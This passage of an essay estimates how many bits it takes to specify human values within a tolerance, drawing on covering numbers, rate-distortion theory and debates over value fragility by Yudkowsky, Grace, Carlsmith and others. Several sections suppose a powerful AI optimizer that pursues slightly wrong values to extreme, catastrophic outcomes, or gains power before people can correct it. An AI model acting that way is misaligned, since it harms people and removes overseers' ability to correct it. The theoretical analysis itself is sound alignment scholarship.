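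## How much precision an indeterminate target allows

Maria's acceptable ways of reflecting may lead to different endpoints that are close together. Suppose ambition has a weight of 0.47 at one endpoint and 0.49 at another. A description that uses 0.48 is off by 0.01 in either case, which may be accurate enough. So even if nothing determines exactly what Maria values, her values might still have a useful bit count, depending on the tolerance.

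### Counting to within a tolerance

Suppose a person's values consist of ten weights between 0 and 1, and the receiver already knows what each weight applies to. Sending the exact weights would usually take infinitely many bits, because almost every real number has endless patternless digits. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the sender can divide the range into 50 intervals of width 0.02 and name the one that contains the weight. The receiver then uses the interval's midpoint, which is at most 0.01 off. Naming one of 50 intervals takes log2 50 bits, or about 5.64, so ten weights take about 56 bits and 1,000 weights take about 5,600.

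Mathematicians generalize this with the covering number N(ε), which is the size of the smallest list of descriptions such that every possible target is within a distance ε of at least one of them. Naming an entry on the list takes log2 N(ε) bits, a quantity that Kolmogorov studied in the 1950s and called ε-entropy. In the example, N(0.01) is 50^10, or about 10^17.

| Tolerance | Intervals per weight | Bits for 10 weights | Bits for 1,000 weights |
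|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 23 | about 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 56 | about 5,600 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 90 | about 9,000 |
| 0 | infinitely many | infinite | infinite |

The number of weights affects the count much more than the tolerance does. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds 3.3 bits per weight, whereas having ten times as many weights multiplies the total by ten.

Kolmogorov complexity has a version with a tolerance too. Let K_ε(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output is within ε of x. Then

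K_ε(x) ≤ log2 N(ε) + K(list) + c,

where "list" is the list of descriptions. Some targets take about as many bits as this limit, but a particular person's values could take far fewer. For example, a few words are enough if all 1,000 weights are 0.5.

Covering numbers guarantee that the error never exceeds the tolerance. Shannon's rate–distortion theory instead limits the average error. For a source with known probabilities, it gives the fewest bits per symbol needed to describe the output within that limit.

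### How blur limits useful precision

The next argument is derived from these definitions, not taken from the cited work. A target is acceptable here if the facts about a person and the meaning of "values" do not rule it out. Many targets may be acceptable, because people have unsettled preferences, change over time and could reflect in different ways, and because there are different rules for combining their values.

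Suppose that for each of Maria's ten weights, every number within 0.01 of some central value is acceptable, and no other number is. The highest and lowest acceptable numbers are 0.02 apart, so no description can be closer than 0.01 to both. The range of acceptable numbers therefore limits how small the tolerance can be. A tolerance of 0.001 makes no sense, because there is no single number for the description to be within 0.001 of.

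This floor also makes the count finite. If the sender names the interval that contains the central value and the reader takes its midpoint, that midpoint will be within 0.01 of the central value and therefore acceptable. It will also be within 0.02 of every other acceptable number. So 56 bits are enough to specify an acceptable set of ten weights. Six more decimal places would add about 20 bits per weight, but those bits would only distinguish between targets that fit Maria equally well.

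More generally, if every target within a distance r of some center is acceptable, then

K(an acceptable target) ≤ log2 N(r) + K(list) + c.

A rough estimate of the blur r is enough. Doubling r removes one bit per weight, so someone who can't tell whether it is 0.01 or 0.02 is unsure about only 10 of the 56 bits.

The argument has two limits. First, if even one weight had an exact value, specifying it could still take infinitely many bits, although nothing suggests that brains fix any quantity so precisely. Second, indeterminacy doesn't reduce the number of bits when the acceptable targets are far apart, with nothing acceptable between them. For example, Bob wants to be shown no conspiracy theories before his conversion to them, but wants them every time afterward. Showing them to him half the time would suit neither version of Bob, so the sender still has to choose one version and describe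 it as precisely as before.

### Whether small errors ruin everything

It makes no sense to specify human values more precisely than they are determined, but less precision may be enough if small errors do little harm. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that some small omissions would be disastrous. A mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom could spend the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether either had really happened. Yudkowsky thinks "more than one possible 'single blow'" would destroy all value, though not that every error is this serious.

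MIRI compares this to a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to specify, and if all wrong numbers are equally bad, allowing some error can't reduce that figure. Arbital similarly claims that the value of the result falls rapidly as its imagined 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness mutates.

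Rate–distortion theory shows how many bits tolerating errors could save in that case. If the 8,000 bits have no pattern, the formula for the information in a noisy answer also gives the average number of bits needed to specify each one. If 1% of the bits may be wrong, the specification still needs about 7,350 bits, and if 10% may be wrong, it needs about 4,250. The saving is much larger if the sender knows which bits don't matter. If 90% don't matter, the sender can leave them out and send the other 800.

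Some critics of the fragility argument think most of the details are secondary. Similarly, a few false beliefs about common drugs would make a doctor dangerous, but most of a medical library deals with rarer or less serious matters. If only 1% of a billion-bit description of human values is essential and the reader can fill in the rest tolerably well, the count falls to 10 million bits.

The AI researcher Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that every departure from human values would lose everything. She points out that the standard examples leave out a value entirely, a mistake people make when writing a description by hand. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from many faces will more likely produce something that looks like one. She expects learned values to be imperfect in the same way and therefore much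 less dangerous. She also thinks people may have time to correct an AI system that gains power gradually, so a small initial error need not be permanent.

A simple inequality helps explain the disagreement. Let U be the true utility function and U′ an approximation that differs from it by at most δ for every outcome. Choosing the outcome with the highest U′ then loses at most 2δ of true utility, because U′ overrates the chosen outcome by at most δ and underrates the best one by at most δ. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of ten features, each between 0 and 1. If each weight is off by at most 0.01, the two functions differ by at most 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.2. If the weights average 0.5 and all ten features can reach 1 together, the best possible total is 5, so the loss is at most 4% of that total.

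Leaving out one of ten equally weighted features would lose at most 10% of the value. An omission can destroy all the value only if the missing feature affects how much the others are worth. Boredom may work like this, if an excellent experience loses nearly all its value on the billionth repetition. A very short change can also cause an enormous error. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes essentially one bit but leads to the worst possible outcome. The share of correct bits is therefore a poor measure of how close a description is to the target.

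Nobody has established a better measure. *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* describes fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much a particular kind of error changes the final outcome. Sensitivity depends on what the AI system does with its values and whether anyone can correct it. In the discussion, Wentworth argues that we should first ask under which measure of distance human values are fragile, because two descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation, and vice versa.

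Wentworth also sketches a toy model, which he says has many problems. Each feature of the future has a best level, and moving a distance x away from it loses ½λx² of value, where λ measures how much that feature matters. If levels run from 0 to 1 and the acceptable loss for each feature is 0.0001, a feature with λ = 2 must be within 0.01 of its best level, which takes 5.6 bits to specify. A feature with λ = 0.02 can be 0.1 away, which takes 2.3 bits. At λ = 0.0002, any level is acceptable, so the feature takes no bits. Yudkowsky's essential values and the critics' secondary details could therefore belong to the same utility function, and the number of bits would depend on how many features of each kind it contains.

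### The same tolerance for differences between people

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith asks what the fragility argument implies about people. The argument relies partly on what AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may agree closely about ordinary outcomes but diverge on the extreme ones that a very powerful optimizer can find. The outcome that one function ranks highest may then be no better than a random one under the other. People usually state the argument without specifying how different the functions have to be. If small differences are enough, it applies to differences between humans as well.

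Some people already hold the values that Yudkowsky presents as disastrous. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of excellent experiences inside a simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, agree about many ordinary cases. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them that far, but after that they go to different places.

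Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that each person should trust only their own current values, since reading a book or falling in love might change them slightly. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he asks why the argument wouldn't apply to humans if it applies to AI systems.

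One possible answer is that people's values converge after reflection. In a version of this hope from MIRI's theses, if two projects both succeed in having an AI work out what people would want, a 20% difference in how kind the researchers are might make little difference to the result. Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis." A commenter objects that the argument in his essay would make ordinary population growth bad for everyone, since it adds people with different values. However, few people today can impose their values on everyone else, so differences between them may be harmless even if the same differences would matter in a dictator.

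Anyone counting bits must use the same tolerance to measure one person's values and to decide whether to treat two people as having the same values. Suppose everyone's ten weights are within 0.05 of a common center, and people are spread evenly over that range. The table shows what happens as the tolerance becomes stricter.

| Tolerance | Separate targets among 8 billion people | Bits to specify one target |
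|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.01 | about 10 million | 56 |
| 0.001 | nearly 8 billion | 90 |

The first row takes 33 bits rather than 23 because one description has to be within 0.1 of everyone. The sender does this by getting within 0.05 of the center of the human range, which takes ten intervals per weight. At a precision of 0.01, the human range spans five intervals per weight, which makes 5^10 combinations. At 0.001, there are so many combinations that hardly any two people share one.

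Pairing the 90 bits in the last row with the single target in the first would be a mistake. If the slightest error destroys all value, a high count is defensible, but "human values" then refers to billions of targets unless some rule combines them. Anyone who says that all people share the same values is using a loose tolerance and should accept its lower count. Real values may have far more than ten dimensions, which would raise every figure in the last column but would not remove the tradeoff.

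The right tolerance also depends on the goal. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) distinguishes the chance of surviving from how good the future will be if we survive. A description of human values could be accurate enough to prevent a catastrophe but not to bring about a nearly ideal future. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, which suggests that differences between people's values matter less for avoiding a catastrophe than for reaching a nearly ideal future.

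### Claims that are true of every acceptable target

Some statements about the count can be true even without a single correct count. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine developed a supervaluation theory of vague language, under which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The word "bald", for example, has no exact boundary, but there are many acceptable ways to draw one. "He is bald" is true of a man with no hair and false of a man with a full head of hair, wherever the boundary is drawn. It is neither true nor false of a man who is bald on some acceptable boundaries but not on others.

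We can apply the same test to the claim that human values take more than 100 bits to describe. For a machine with no knowledge of people, this is probably true of every acceptable target. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. Even the imaginary 100-state Turing machine that would find human values by re-running evolution takes about 1,700 bits to write out in a plain table. Nobody can prove that there is no shorter program, but one that fits in 100 bits would be very surprising.

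The claim is less certain for a reader with a language model. The phrase "what people would want after reflection" has about 40 characters, and Shannon's experiments suggest that English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who predicts it well. If the model interprets the phrase in one of the acceptable ways, about 40 bits are enough to describe the target. So if "describe" leaves open which reader is meant, the claim is neither true nor false.

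Whether the claim "human values take more bits than the training signal supplies" is true also depends on how many bits the signal supplies. Suppose the reader already understands the relevant features, the tolerance is 0.01, and it is indeterminate whether a person's values have 1,000 weights or 100,000. Specifying the weights then takes about 5,600 bits on one acceptable count and 564,000 on the other. If a developer's data carry 1,000 bits about those weights, the claim is true on both counts. If they carry a million, it is false on both. If they carry 100,000, the data are enough for the smaller target but not the larger, and no further study of people would settle whether the claim is true.

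Some comparisons are true even when the number of bits is indeterminate. For example, whichever acceptable target one chooses, describing it to the same reader with a stricter tolerance never takes fewer bits. In the same way, "Either he is bald or he isn't" is true wherever one draws the boundary of baldness.

Supervaluation doesn't determine which targets, tolerances and readers are acceptable. If machines rigged to print one chosen string were acceptable readers, no statement that human values take many bits could be true. Excluding those machines doesn't settle whether a reader with a language model should count. Supervaluation also handles only indeterminacy, not ignorance. The existing estimates are mostly upper bounds, so a claim that human values take at least a billion bits could be false of every acceptable target without anyone knowing it.

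### Whether there is anything to approximate

All this assumes that the acceptable targets are close enough together for an approximation to be useful. Großmann gives reasons to doubt this, arguing that human values don't define a "unique, static alignment target" and that alignment is neither solvable in general nor sufficient to make AI safe. He separates three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and dealing with a target that changes.

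Even a narrow goal can involve a disputed choice. In a study of how computers represent words, researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

The target may also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. If alignment depends on consequences, whether the system acted as it should have may depend on a pathogen that didn't exist at the time. Collecting more information about people's present values wouldn't settle that question.

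Großmann considers the reply that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many applications don't require perfect behavior, but says rare failures can add up or spread when many people use a system. For example, a system that handles a billion requests a day and gets one in a million wrong makes 1,000 mistakes a day. That error rate is acceptable if the mistakes are minor, but not if any of them could cause a disaster.

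The best argument for approximation is that a vague boundary still leaves many cases clear. The Earth's atmosphere has no exact edge, but it is certainly more than 10 kilometers thick. Similarly, reasonable people may disagree about how to weigh freedom against safety, but hardly any acceptable set of values favors removing the oxygen from the air. As in CEV, developers can aim for the values people share and leave the rest to people. Großmann's position is compatible with much of this, since he accepts that people can manage conflicting objectives without resolving them and that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

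The two sides disagree about how the blur compares with the tolerance that safety requires. If safety requires every weight to be within 0.02 of every acceptable target, the 56-bit description is good enough when the blur is 0.01, but no description of any length is good enough when the blur is 0.1. Nobody has measured either quantity for human values, and both probably vary from one decision to another. The blur may be small when the decision is whether to poison a city's water and large when it is whether people should merge with machines.

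The comparison is harder when the target changes. If the target moves by at most 0.001 a year, a description that starts out exact will stay within 0.01 of it for ten years, and people could then revise the description. Grace's hope that people can correct AI systems as they go fits this case well. But Großmann worries that the systems themselves may shift the target, in which case the rate of change isn't a fixed fact about people that developers could measure beforehand.
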